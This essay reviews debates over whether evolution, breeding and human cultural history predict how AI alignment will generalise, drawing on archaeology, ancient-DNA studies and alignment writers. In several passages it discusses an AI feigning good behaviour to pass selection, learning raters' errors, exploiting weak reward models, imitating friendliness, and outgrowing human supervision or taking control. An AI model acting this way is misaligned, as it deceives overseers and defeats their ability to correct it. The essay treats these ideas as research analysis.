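Byrnes also uses the three ingredients to answer Pope, whose calculation about culture concerned how much learning passes from one generation to the next. Byrnes thinks the calculation covers only the first ingredient. Pope had also suggested that an AI's progress in a field would depend on how fast it gathered new data there. Byrnes calls this nonsense if it means that data alone set the limit. He argues that some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of measurements, and that the data needed to answer a question often already exist, poorly analysed, in published papers.

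Sugar is an example of how the ingredients produce a distribution shift from within. Somebody boils cane juice to see what happens. Others taste the crystals, like them and keep the method, and later generations add refineries, chocolate and soft drinks. People have changed their own environment, and their old taste for sugar now gives them tooth decay. Trying things and keeping what works still succeeds in the new environment, but it does not correct the taste.

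Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the point at which AI systems acquire all three ingredients. In January 2025, he thought no public model had all three to any significant degree. He guesses the transition will take perhaps a couple of years rather than happen overnight, and he expects people to waste that time. He also distinguishes it from bigger models and AIs that design better AIs, two kinds of progress that people often have in mind. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains, so they needed no equivalent of either.

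### Breeding

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) offered animal breeding as a better analogy than natural selection because people can deliberately shape how an AI learns. The breeder corresponds to the developer, selection over many generations to training, and the animal to the trained system. A breeder checks every litter, whereas humans evolved for 100,000 years without any such oversight.

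Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks that if someone bred humans to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction), they would quite likely be both across the whole range of human behaviour we see today. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully continued the breeding programme, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. He also sees nothing in foreseeable AI development that would require one big leap from a weak system to a strong one, because developers can keep training systems as their intelligence gradually rises. He still agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI has a good chance of taking control from humanity.

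In his scenario, the breeders improve along with those they breed, which is why the process could go so far, but errors can also build up. If each generation of breeders has a 99% chance of passing on friendliness intact, and nobody repairs failures, the chance that it survives 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per generation, it is about 90%. The scheme therefore depends on very reliable breeders or on a way to notice and repair mistakes.

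Boudry and Friederich give a theoretical reason for using breeding as the model for AI development. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat natural selection as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, variation is blind, changes are small, and traits pass only from parents to offspring. AI development is less like evolution in the wild because developers have some idea beforehand of what a change will do, sometimes redesign systems from scratch, and borrow features from one another's systems. They allow that selection in a competitive market might still favour selfish systems by accident.

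One defender of the comparison, replying to the 2025 book, points to dogs. Dogs react to human faces with a surge of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, and have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of those that do come from lines bred for aggression. Nobody thinks dogs have gone wrong because they don't maximize their fitness, and the writer finds it just as odd to fault a chatbot for not maximizing its reward. The writer expects gradient descent to work even better than breeding, because it doesn't depend on useful mutations. Developers also choose what to reward, whereas people can find cruelty rewarding. But the writer admits that a superintelligent dog might not be safe, because it might decide to replace us with better owners.

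Breeding has also had many unwanted results. Pugs and bulldogs have trouble breathing, a problem breeders could hear while they selected for flat faces. The nearest AI parallel is a chatbot that flatters its users. The egg-laying hens that began to bully each other are closer to what worries Soares, because their breeder counted eggs and did not record how each hen treated the others. Once someone notices the bullying, the breeder can select whole coops by their combined egg production.

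A trait that nobody thinks to check is harder to correct. A member of MIRI's staff, speaking personally, gives the example of a tiger's orange coat, which is conspicuous to us but hides it well from deer, because they can barely tell orange from green. Developers may have similar blind spots. The same person adds that a breeder starts with an animal whose basic nature is well known, while an AI developer does not. In reply, a critic of the book points out that developers can give a network billions of examples of the behaviour they want, and that nobody could breed a dog to speak English.

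The record of breeding is reassuring about behaviour that a breeder can observe, which covers a great deal. But no dog has worked out what its breeder was selecting for and behaved well in order to be allowed to breed, and a capable AI might do the equivalent. Dogs also never learned to remake their surroundings, so their history includes nothing like the distribution shift that Ev's humans brought on themselves.

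### Judging an outcome and bringing it about

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the reverse of Soares's claim by analogy with people. Most people can judge whether an outcome would be good long before they could bring it about. In his analogy, human judgement corresponds to an AI's grasp of values, the power to act corresponds to its capabilities, and developers supply judgements for the system to learn from. Byrnes restates the idea by saying that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against anyone making one.

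Millidge gives five arguments, the first from engineering. When developers train a chatbot on human ratings, they usually also train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The reward model is often just a small layer on top of a much larger network, and it works well without much effort. The second argument is that a system unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and usually do fine, while a system unsure how to reach a goal has to explore.

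Millidge's third argument is that checking is generally easier than finding. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but someone given only 8,051 who tries each prime in turn will not find a factor until the 23rd attempt. Christiano likewise thinks that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research. Millidge's fourth argument is that most human problems come from not knowing what we want or being unable to get it, and very few from mistaking bad situations for good ones. His fifth is that young children know very well what they want, even in new situations, years before they can do much about it.

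A small reward model works because the large network beneath it has learned so much, so its size shows that values are easy to extract in familiar situations. It shows less about situations absent from the network's training. Caution is a sensible rule for rare surprises, but a system that treated everything unfamiliar as bad would reject most of the discoveries people built it to make. The multiplication example makes checking look too easy, because a product is either right or wrong, while the effects of a new drug or law may take decades to appear.

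The claim that people rarely mistake bad for good is the most doubtful of the five. Byrnes mentions research on dangerous viruses, where he thinks the risk of a catastrophic leak far outweighs the benefits. Governments fund some of this work, so it continues with their approval, not because everyone is trying and failing to stop it. An AI that faithfully learned what those governments approve of would approve of the research too.

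*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* discusses the difference between knowing what is good and wanting it. Neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions that fit their training data, which helps a system that acts intelligently in training to do so elsewhere. The post argues that this tendency helps much less with acting in line with human values. On this account, showing that an AI understands what its supervisors want does not remove the main danger.

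Christiano agrees with part of this, although he is hopeful about breeding. He thinks a system is more likely to learn how its environment works than to learn a general habit of being nice. Training data always contain mistakes, and a system that predicts the mistakes will score better than one that does what people meant. For example, if raters regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the system that has learned what raters prefer will score highest.

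Millidge has mainly shown that an AI can know what we would think of an outcome, and he leaves several problems open. Somebody still has to decide whose values an AI should have, and he says that he does not fully understand how to instil them in systems that act from habit as well as from explicit plans. He also warns that a powerful system trained to maximise its score from a much weaker reward model may find answers that the reward model wrongly rates as excellent.

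### Whether anyone is watching

Byrnes thinks Millidge and Soares disagree partly because they have different AI systems in mind. Millidge's argument works if the AI is firmly motivated to do what people want, since that motive can guide it in situations where people could not have acted. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that the motive would stay firm as the AI's ideas and options changed. How much this matters depends on how closely people supervise the changes.

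If people take part in almost every step, they can judge each new option as it appears. Suppose an AI finds a cheap way to alter people's moods through the water supply. Its supervisors can object when the system reports this, even if they hadn't foreseen it. As Millidge says, people can judge ideas they wouldn't have come up with themselves. This arrangement is much like careful breeding. Byrnes thinks many optimists imagine it because people worked with chatbots this way when he wrote.

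He doubts that human supervision will last, because a system that can learn on its own becomes far more productive when it does not have to wait for people to keep up. He applies this argument to the plan to use AI to solve alignment. Tools that make human researchers 50% faster are compatible with supervision, but he thinks that a tenfold speed-up, or replacing the researchers, would require the systems whose alignment is in question.

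Another hope is that an autonomous system could keep its good motives, perhaps because it works only on set technical problems. Soares has argued that open-ended discovery requires a mind to examine its own thinking, and that this will lead it to reconsider what it wants. Byrnes is unsure. He thinks the answer depends on how the system learned to make discoveries, and he calls this step neither fine by default nor doomed. He also worries that solving the problems people set would not be enough, because people need better judgement about what to do, as the virus research shows. An AI that tried to improve their judgement could not simply take its values from their present preferences.

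Developers might also fix a system's motives more directly than Ev could, using tools to inspect its internal workings. Byrnes finds this only slightly encouraging, because the motives would then have to hold through unlimited rounds of new ideas with no one to correct them. No historical case resembles that, and neither does his story, since Ev never tried it.

He also mentions an option he calls a cop-out, in which developers try to give AIs social and moral drives like our own and then accept whatever those AIs come to want. He compares this to parents, most of whom are content to leave the world to their grandchildren without knowing what they will value. He does not think current training methods give AIs such drives by default, and overall he leans towards pessimism.

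The analogies therefore apply to different stages as much as they compete with each other. The breeding analogy and Millidge's comparison fit a system whose new options people can still examine, and the story of Ev fits one that has developed past that point. Pope's comparison lies somewhere between, because a child grows up among people who can correct it but did not choose its rewards.

| Analogy | Who plays the developer | What plays the training | Distinctive prediction about AI |
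|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection (Soares, Yudkowsky) | Nobody | Selection of genes | Abilities carry over to new situations and alignment does not |
| One person's life (Pope) | Nobody | Learning from reward and experience | Values still resemble what training rewarded after a large gain in ability |
| Ev (Byrnes) | A designer who leaves | Learning from innate drives | The system's own discoveries lead it to wants that nobody foresaw |
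| Breeding (Christiano) | A breeder who stays | Repeated selection for chosen traits | Good behaviour lasts while careful selection continues, perhaps far beyond human ability |
| Judging and doing (Millidge) | People who give judgements | Learning from those judgements | The system can judge outcomes that it cannot yet bring about |

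## Did human power rise abruptly while human biology stood still?

Soares, Yudkowsky and Pope disagree about why humans became so powerful, but all three assume it happened much faster than human genes could change. Yudkowsky dates the rise to roughly the last 50,000 years. Archaeology and genetics support the assumption well for the last few centuries but much less well for the period around 50,000 years ago.

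### Fifteen thousand generations

The oldest known fossils of our species come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are about 300,000 years old. The Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018) also lists early skulls from Florisbad in South Africa (260,000 years old) and Omo Kibish in Ethiopia (195,000). Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson's *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (2026) dates the spread out of Africa to the last 50,000 years and the separate beginnings of farming in several regions to the last 10,000. Other accounts put the first farming about 12,000 years ago. The population figures below are rounded estimates, and the older ones could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

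| Event | Years ago | Generations of 20 years | World population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jebel Irhoud fossils | 300,000 | 15,000 | Unknown, but very small |
| Spread out of Africa | 50,000 | 2,500 | Unknown, but small |
| First farming | 12,000 | 600 | About 5 million |
| First writing | 5,000 | 250 | Tens of millions |
| Start of industry | 250 | 12 or 13 | About 800 million |
| Today | 0 | 0 | More than 8 billion |

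On a graph of the whole 300,000 years, the population line stays close to zero and then turns almost straight up at the right-hand edge. People alive at the time saw something different. A village of 1,000 people that always grew at the world's average rate can illustrate what they saw, assuming that the species began with only 10,000 people and numbered 250 million in the year 1 and a billion in 1800.

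| Period | Time for the population to double | People added to the village in one generation |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming | about 32,000 years | less than one |
| First farming to the year 1 | about 1,800 years | 8 |
| Year 1 to 1800 | 900 years | 16 |
| 1800 to 2022 | 74 years | about 200 |

Before 1800, hardly anyone could have noticed this growth within a lifetime.

A curve can also bend sharply without anything new happening at the bend. A commenter on Jan Kulveit's *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, suggests that more people produce more technology, which in turn supports more people. In the simplest version of this feedback, the population *P* grows in proportion to its own square, and the time it needs to grow from *P*₁ to *P*₂ follows from that:

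$$\frac{dP}{dt} = kP^2, \qquad T = \frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{1}{P_1} - \frac{1}{P_2}\right)$$

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, although the rule never changes. Growth from 250 million people to a billion took 1,800 years. If we choose *k* to match that, growth from 5 million to 250 million should have taken about 118,000 years, but it took about 10,000. Even if there were 10 million people when farming began, the formula gives 58,000 years. Growth from one billion to eight billion should have taken 525 years, and it took 222. The formula is crude, but it suggests that farming and industry sped up growth beyond what the feedback alone would have produced.

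Another commenter on Kulveit's post thinks farming is a better candidate for a sharp left turn than the origin of our species, because early *Homo sapiens* spent most of its history as hunter-gatherers with tools much like those of its rivals. The commenter adds that farming began independently in six places. The people in those places had lived apart for thousands of years, so one new mutation can't have started it in all of them. They may have shared an older ability that farming required, but then something else determined when they used it.

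### Tools before our species

Technology accumulated for a very long time before anyone farmed. To find out when cumulative culture began, Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps it took to make stone tools at different times. To see how complex tools can become without cumulative culture, they used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, experiments in which inexperienced people chipped stone, and random flaking.

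Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that toolmaking took 1 to 6 steps until 1.8 million years ago, 4 to 7 steps from then until about 600,000 years ago, and 5 to 18 steps after that. The earliest range is within that of the comparison cases. Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors probably depended on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. That is twice the age of the Jebel Irhoud fossils, and perhaps earlier than the split between our ancestors and the Neanderthals.

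If they are right, the start of cumulative culture did not quickly give anyone dominance over the planet. The most complex toolmaking gained 11 steps over 600,000 years, or about one step every 2,700 generations if the gains came evenly. Pope could answer that accumulation compounds, so we should expect a slow start. But he compares culture to a reserve that humans suddenly managed to tap, and the change was not very sudden if the first farms appeared half a million years after cumulative culture began.

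The date is disputed. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the earliest evidence to between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, and this evidence includes spears with stone tips that people had to prepare and attach separately. Others have argued for a much earlier start, in the Oldowan, a simple style of toolmaking that first appeared about 2.6 million years ago. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make the tools. We would expect an unbroken record if parents taught children, but also if each generation could easily work out the method again. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* treats the second explanation as plausible.

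Counting steps is also only one way to measure complexity. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* looks at how the parts of a technique depend on one another. By that measure, striking a flake from a stone involved four nested levels of action in the Oldowan and six in the late Acheulean, a later tradition known for its handaxes. *Complexity and technological evolution* finds no dataset good enough to test whether technology in general grows more complex over time. Archaeologists also have mostly stone to study, because wood, hide and fibre rot.

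### The revolution of 50,000 years ago

Yudkowsky's figure of 50,000 years matches an older view in archaeology that modern behaviour appeared suddenly at about that time. In Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* (2002), the Stanford archaeologist Richard Klein proposes that a mutation about 45,000 years ago caused the change by reorganizing the brain without enlarging it, and perhaps made modern speech possible.

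Klein's evidence comes partly from caves on the South African coast. People who camped there between 120,000 and 60,000 years ago hunted eland, a fairly docile antelope, but rarely the more dangerous buffalo. They did not fish, seldom made tools from bone and left no undisputed art. People who lived in the same caves about 20,000 years ago did all of these things. Klein also compares two migrations. Africans with modern-looking bodies moved into the Middle East about 100,000 years ago and retreated when the climate cooled, but those who entered Europe about 40,000 years ago replaced the Neanderthals within a few thousand years.

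If Klein's mutation occurred, it would give Soares and Yudkowsky a precedent for a tiny change in individual brains having enormous effects. But it would not support the claim that human biology stood still, because a biological change would have caused the jump.

McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argue that the change was not sudden. They found many of its supposed signs in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, including bone tools, long-distance trade, specialized hunting, pigment and decoration. These finds come from sites far apart in space and time, so McBrearty and Brooks think modern behaviour developed gradually in Africa and people later took it elsewhere. In their view, earlier archaeologists saw a revolution because they knew the European record much better than the African one. When newcomers bring a full set of skills to a region, the local record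 will show a sudden change even if the skills took 200,000 years to develop.

Klein suspected that some barbed bone harpoons from the Congo, apparently 90,000 years old, had slipped down from a younger layer, because they show less wear than the animal bones found with them. He also asked why early examples were so rare if people could make them. The question is reasonable, but small groups leave few objects behind, and archaeologists had dug far less in Africa than in Europe.

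He admitted that nobody could test the mutation directly, since fossils don't preserve the details of brains. But he said that numerous modern artefacts from Africa that were indisputably much older than 45,000 years would refute it. Later findings have mostly gone against him. According to American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins*, geneticists found a gene variant once thought unique to modern humans in Neanderthal DNA too, and archaeologists have found pigments, pierced beads and burials associated with Neanderthals. Scerri and Will (2023) reviewed the newer African evidence in *The revolution that still isn't*. The introduction to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's interview with them, *Revisiting the Dawn of Human Cognition with Eleanor Scerri Manuel Will*, calls the popular story of a cognitive revolution "almost certainly wrong".

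People spread into many more places about 50,000 years ago, but this expansion is poor evidence that their ability to think suddenly improved.

### Whether brains stopped changing

*The evolution of modern human brain shape* (Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz, 2018) reconstructs the space inside the braincase from scans of 20 fossil skulls. The Jebel Irhoud brains, at about 1,400 millilitres, were already within the modern size range, but they were longer and lower than ours. The braincase became rounder over time and reached its present shape between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. It bulged most over the parietal lobes, which help with planning and tool use, and the cerebellum, which coordinates movement and contributes to language.

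If the rounder shape reflects a reorganized brain, human biology was changing until shortly before people spread around the world, and perhaps during the spread. Neubauer and his co-authors think the change was gradual and accompanied the gradual appearance of modern behaviour. But according to Archaeology Magazine's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018), four of their skulls are 120,000 to 115,000 years old, and the next oldest is about 36,000 years old. With no skulls from the nearly 80,000 years, or 4,000 generations, in between, the sample can show that the shape changed during that time, but not how quickly.

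A second team doubts that the brain changed much. In *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, Zollikofer and colleagues (2022) compared fossil children and adults from Ethiopia with living people. The inside of a fossil child's braincase looked like that of a modern child, and differences appeared only as the face and the base of the skull kept growing. Since a child's brain reaches most of its size early, this suggests that the face, not the brain, made the fossil adults' skulls longer. They attribute the difference to diet and way of life, and conclude that brains have not evolved substantially in 200,000 years.

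Some genetic evidence points the other way. In *Neandertal Introgression Sheds Light on Modern Human Endocranial Globularity*, Gunz, Tilot and colleagues (2019) found stretches of Neanderthal DNA in living people that are associated with a slightly less round braincase. These stretches also affect genes involved in producing nerve cells and insulating their fibres, so the roundness is probably related to the brain. But people with slightly rounder heads aren't known to think any better, and a change in anatomy need not have caused a change in behaviour.

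Brain size alone explains even less of the rise in human power. In *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023) report that brains in our wider family grew fourfold over seven million years, in irregular bursts and in at least three separate lineages of *Homo*. Only one of those lineages went on to farm and build cities. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that primate brains crossed a critical threshold as they grew, but it is hard to say that this threshold was a matter of volume when brains grew in the other lineages too. We can't test whether Neanderthals would have crossed it later had they survived.

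Culture may have altered the brain. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* describes experiments in which people with a particular pattern of connections beneath the left frontal lobe were better at making Acheulean tools, and training changed the learners' connections. If toolmaking helped people survive, selection could have favoured brains that learned it easily, and those brains could then have learned harder techniques. In that case, biology and culture were changing together, and neither stood still.

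### Selection since farming

Human genes have kept changing since farming began. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. A gene variant can become more common through selection, chance or migration, so the researchers tested whether the date when someone lived helped predict their variants after accounting for how everyone in the sample was related. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had very probably made a variant steadily more or less common, and estimate that there are at least 3,800 such places.

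The typical strength of selection, *s*, was 0.86%. In their model, a variant's frequency *p* changes over *t* generations as follows:

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{s\,t}{2}$$

Akbari and his co-authors count 29 years to a generation, so 10,000 years is about 345 generations. In that time, a variant would rise from a frequency of 10% to about 33%, which is fast by evolutionary standards. But over the 250 years since industrialization began, the same variant would rise only from 33% to about 34%, while the human population grew tenfold.

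Colbran and colleagues found far fewer cases of selection. They tested 7,244 people from five regions and found 31 clear signals, 24 of them in Europe and none in Africa or South Asia. Selection may have continued in Africa without being detected. Even in Europe, where the data are best, their method had only about a 50% chance of detecting selection of 2%, so it would miss most of the weaker selection that Akbari's team reports.

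Many of the strongest signals concern disease, diet and skin colour, which have little to do with how people came to dominate the planet. One result from Akbari's team seems more relevant. They combined thousands of genetic variants associated today with higher intelligence test scores into a single score, and found that it had risen by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years. (A standard deviation measures how widely people differ.) This is a serious reason to doubt that human minds have stayed the same since the Stone Age.

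But I don't think it explains much of the rise in human power. The shift is in the genetic score, which predicts only part of how people perform. If this score accounted for 10% of the variation in test results, a shift of 0.74 would correspond to about 0.23 standard deviations on the tests. The researchers measured the variants' effects in industrial societies, and nobody knows what effects they had in Bronze Age herders. Brain volume showed no trend, and many of the same variants are associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, which may be closer to what selection acted on.

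The genetic shift also came too early to explain the rise in human power. Most of it happened more than 2,000 years ago, so the variants had nearly stopped changing before the steepest part of the rise. In Iceland, selection over the last century favoured variants associated with less schooling, but Icelanders did not become less technologically capable.

### Kulveit's spell

If brains and genes were changing only slowly, something else determined how fast human power grew. Pope proposes that it was culture's ability to preserve what brains learn. Kulveit thinks this misreads the history of evolution. Animals have many ways to pass on what one generation has acquired, including teaching, imitation, the chemical environment of the womb and the dams that beavers leave behind. He also points to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform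 it. They make up about 10% of the neurons in some parts of a monkey's cortex, and Kulveit thinks they could allow offspring to learn a great deal from their parents.

He therefore doubts that a shortage of capacity held our ancestors back. A telephone line could always carry more information than two people's speech, but nobody used the extra capacity until people connected a modem at each end. Symbolic language may have been a similar change, letting people use every existing channel better and coordinate many brains at once.

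To show how this differs from Pope's account, Kulveit imagines a world in which repeating a certain 128-bit string exactly casts a spell that raises a person's fitness by 50%. The string is only as long as 16 characters of ordinary computer text, so any ape that can imitate could pass it on. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible strings, and nobody finds the right one for millions of years. Once somebody does, it spreads rapidly. Even if the spell passed only from parents to children, the odds that a given person knew it would multiply by 1.5 each generation, and it would spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population in about 23 generations. An observer who had measured only how much the apes could learn from each other would have had no warning.

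Cannell replied that Kulveit's animal channels are beside the point, because without symbolic language none of them can carry much general knowledge about the world. Kulveit seems happy to accept this, since it makes the decisive step an invention rather than an increase in capacity. But his evidence about mirror neurons is weaker than he suggests, because a neuron that responds when a monkey sees someone crack a nut doesn't show how much the monkey learns about cracking nuts.

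Kulveit argues that the human jump may have come from a lucky discovery, and that nobody knows that it didn't. He adds that we can't infer the cause from the differences between modern humans and chimpanzees, because our genes have had about ten thousand generations to adapt to life with culture. Similarly, chihuahuas are gentler than wolves, but that doesn't mean that their ancestors had latent gentleness. This argument weakens Pope's conclusion more than his proposed mechanism, because Pope wrote that evolution has no bearing on AI forecasts *if* we understand what caused the human jump, and Kulveit denies that we do.

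The archaeological record also limits how quickly human power could have risen. If a single discovery had given people great power within a few dozen generations, tools, art and settlement should all have changed together. McBrearty and Brooks looked for such a change in Africa and did not find one. Speech leaves no fossils, so it may still have begun suddenly, but its effects accumulated over tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

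### Minds or societies

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model in which ability can rise or fall while brains stay the same. He wanted to explain why the people of Tasmania, whom rising seas had cut off from Australia, apparently lost skills such as making bone tools. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies turn out worse than the original, but a few turn out better by luck. The average skill then changes in each generation by

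$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Here *α* is how far a typical copy falls short, *β* is how much copies vary, and *N* is the number of learners. A larger group is more likely to include someone who improves on the original. Skill grows only if *N* is above a certain threshold:

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

If *α*/*β* is 8 for making a fishing net and 9 for making a warm coat, the thresholds are about 1,700 and 4,600 people. A population of 4,000 would get better at making nets from one generation to the next and gradually forget how to make coats, with no change in anybody's brain.

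Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the model in 2009 to many small groups that exchange members. They found that contact between groups can help in much the same way as a larger population. They used genetic data to estimate past population densities and argued that Europe at the time of its supposed revolution was about as densely populated as Africa had been when modern behaviour first appeared there. Population density would then explain why the same skills appeared at such different times, with no need for a mutation.

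Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that the models link population to culture only under implausible conditions. People often learn from a parent, for instance, rather than from the best craftsman in the region. They also argued that the models' predictions conflict with evidence from archaeology and recent hunter-gatherers. Experiments give the idea some support, but *Complexity and technological evolution* notes that they concern whether larger groups keep a complex technique, not whether they invent more complex ones. Group size is therefore one plausible influence among several, and the Tasmanian case is weak evidence for it.

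Even so, Henrich's formula is useful for separating the contributions of individuals and society to human power. The values of *α* and *β* depend largely on how well individuals learn, and humans differ from other apes in this ability. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports no evidence that chimpanzees have built up any tool with more than three parts, and having more chimpanzees would probably not change that. The number of learners and the stock of skill they start from are properties of a society, and both grew enormously between the first farmers and the first engineers, while individual brains changed little.

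Soares gives the Moon landing as an example. A commenter on Kulveit's post points out that the astronauts and engineers had trained for years in skills that other people had accumulated, and that the flight was only a small step beyond what those people had already done. The landing is therefore much stronger evidence of what human brains can do over hundreds of generations than of how far one mind can go beyond its training.

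Since farming began, and especially since about 1800, human societies have gained power far faster than natural selection could have improved their members. The brains that made this possible evolved much more slowly, over a much longer period, and for most of their history they gave people no such power. There is little support for the broader claim that human minds suddenly became powerful 50,000 years ago with no biological change. The start date is doubtful, the behaviour cited as evidence appeared piecemeal, and the brain may still have been changing.

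## Does AI development contain what made the human rise fast?

Pope, Kulveit and Henrich explain the rise of human power differently, but in all three accounts people gained power quickly through what they learned and passed on, while their genes changed slowly. AI could rise the same way if AI systems began to keep and improve what they learn much faster than training can change them. The room for such a rise depends partly on how much training already achieves.

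### How much each optimizer can store

The human genome contains about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so each base, which can be any of four letters, holds two bits. The whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of that is repetitive. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that natural selection could add only a handful of bits to our ancestors' genome in each generation.

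A simplified case shows why the figure is so low. Suppose half of all children die before they can breed, and their genes alone determine which half. Each survivor has passed one yes-or-no test, which supplies one bit of information. In reality, luck causes many of the deaths, so those deaths supply less information. The exact limit depends on how organisms mate and mutate. But even at ten bits per generation, the 15,000 generations since the oldest known fossils of our species would have added only about 19 kilobytes, or roughly ten pages of typed text.

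Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the human genome. Gradient descent can adjust all of these parameters after each batch of text. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a network learns far more from a thousand batches than the genome did in a thousand generations.

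Defenders of the analogy point out that, under simplifying assumptions, the two procedures move in the same direction. Let *w* be a list of parameters, *f*(*w*) their fitness and *ε* a small random mutation. Then

$$f(w + \varepsilon) \approx f(w) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla f(w)$$

The gradient, ∇*f*, is the direction of steepest improvement, and a mutation raises fitness if it points at least partly that way. If selection keeps those mutations and discards the rest, their sideways components cancel on average, leaving a step along the gradient. But this is much less efficient than gradient descent, which calculates the direction and takes the whole step along it. If a mutation changes all *n* parameters at random, a typical successful one has only about 0.8/√*n* of its length in the useful direction. With 405 billion parameters, that is about one part in 800,000.

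Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that natural selection has one advantage, that it can try entirely different ways of building an organism. Gradient descent only adjusts numbers within a fixed design. Llama has 126 layers, each doing roughly four operations in sequence, so it can take only about 500 sequential steps before it produces its next token (a word or word fragment).

### Opposite conclusions from the same facts

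Yudkowsky and Soares accept that these differences matter, and they advise readers to use biological analogies with care. But the differences make them more pessimistic about AI, because they think love and friendship arose in humans partly through features of natural selection that gradient descent lacks.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the genome was too small to hold a complete guide to lying. Our ancestors needed to look honest long before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe, and the simplest way for evolution to achieve that was to make them actually care about honesty. A model trained by gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it has less need of that shortcut. It can also learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it can likewise imitate friendliness without becoming friendly.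 They don't expect developers to get human values by training AIs in simulated tribes either, because evolution also produced lions, which routinely kill other lions' cubs.

Pope starts from the same technical facts and concludes that developers, who can correct a network on every token, have much more control over an AI than natural selection had over people. One reader who gave up the evolution analogy after reading Pope thought this extra feedback might matter a great deal, but admitted to occasionally changing their mind about it.

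Extra feedback makes a network more closely match whatever the feedback measures, including the graders' mistakes that worry Christiano. So the comparison does not show whether an AI's goals will be the ones its developers intended.

The comparison is more informative about sudden jumps, and there it supports Pope. Selection could put so little into the genome that nearly everything people now know had to accumulate outside it. Gradient descent can put a large share of human knowledge into a network before anyone uses it, which leaves less to gain in a later jump.

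Yudkowsky and Soares also give a reason to expect further gains. They compare the language models of 2024 to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their past but can't form new memories. The models could draw on their training text but not on what a user had told them the day before. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that these models made up for shallow thinking with a vast store of memorized patterns, and noted in August 2025 that newer models already seemed less shallow.

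### A fast learner inside the slow one

Reasoning models partly get around the limit on depth by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each token can build on all the earlier ones, so a network that takes 500 steps per token can take up to 5 million in a chain of 10,000 tokens. The model can also try an approach, detect a mistake and try something else along the way. Developers train this skill with reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check.

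A reader of Pope's essay asked whether this had brought back two-level optimization, with reinforcement learning as the slow outer process and reasoning within a chain of thought as the fast inner one. The reader suggested that very long chains on hard problems come close to meeting Pope's three conditions for a human-like jump.

Another participant gave two reasons for doubting this. Training can adjust a network based on a chain's contents, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. A new chain also starts with everything the network already knows, including a great deal about human values, while a newborn has to learn such things from scratch. But the participant expected developers to eventually give up the ability to train on a chain's contents, because human language is probably not the best medium for every kind of problem.

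It is also unclear what counts as a lifetime in AI development. If it is a single chain of reasoning during training, AI development already does what evolution could not, because a successful chain makes similar reasoning more likely in all later ones. So models trained on their own output do accumulate something, at least where a program can check the result.

The comparison with evolution looks closer after training. A model may spend hours learning how a company's software works, but when the session ends it loses whatever it didn't write down, much as the octopus's learning is lost. Pope's calculation about earlier models concerned the computing power used for training, and he was probably right that little of it is wasted. But models now do a great deal of work after training. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026),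 each researcher at OpenAI ran AI agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day in October 2026, 11 times as much as in May.

What agents learn as they work may be a reserve of the kind Pope thought AI lacked. Its size is unknown, since much of what they learn may be trivial, specific to one task or already in the network. Developers also collect some records of agents' work and train later models on them, so some of it is not lost.

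Agents can already carry some knowledge between sessions by saving notes and programs for later agents to read. Notes don't change the network, so they help only if a later agent finds them, has room to read them and understands them. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* says the claim that AI can't learn after training is becoming harder to defend. But its examples are of AI helping people build the next model, not of a finished model that keeps learning.

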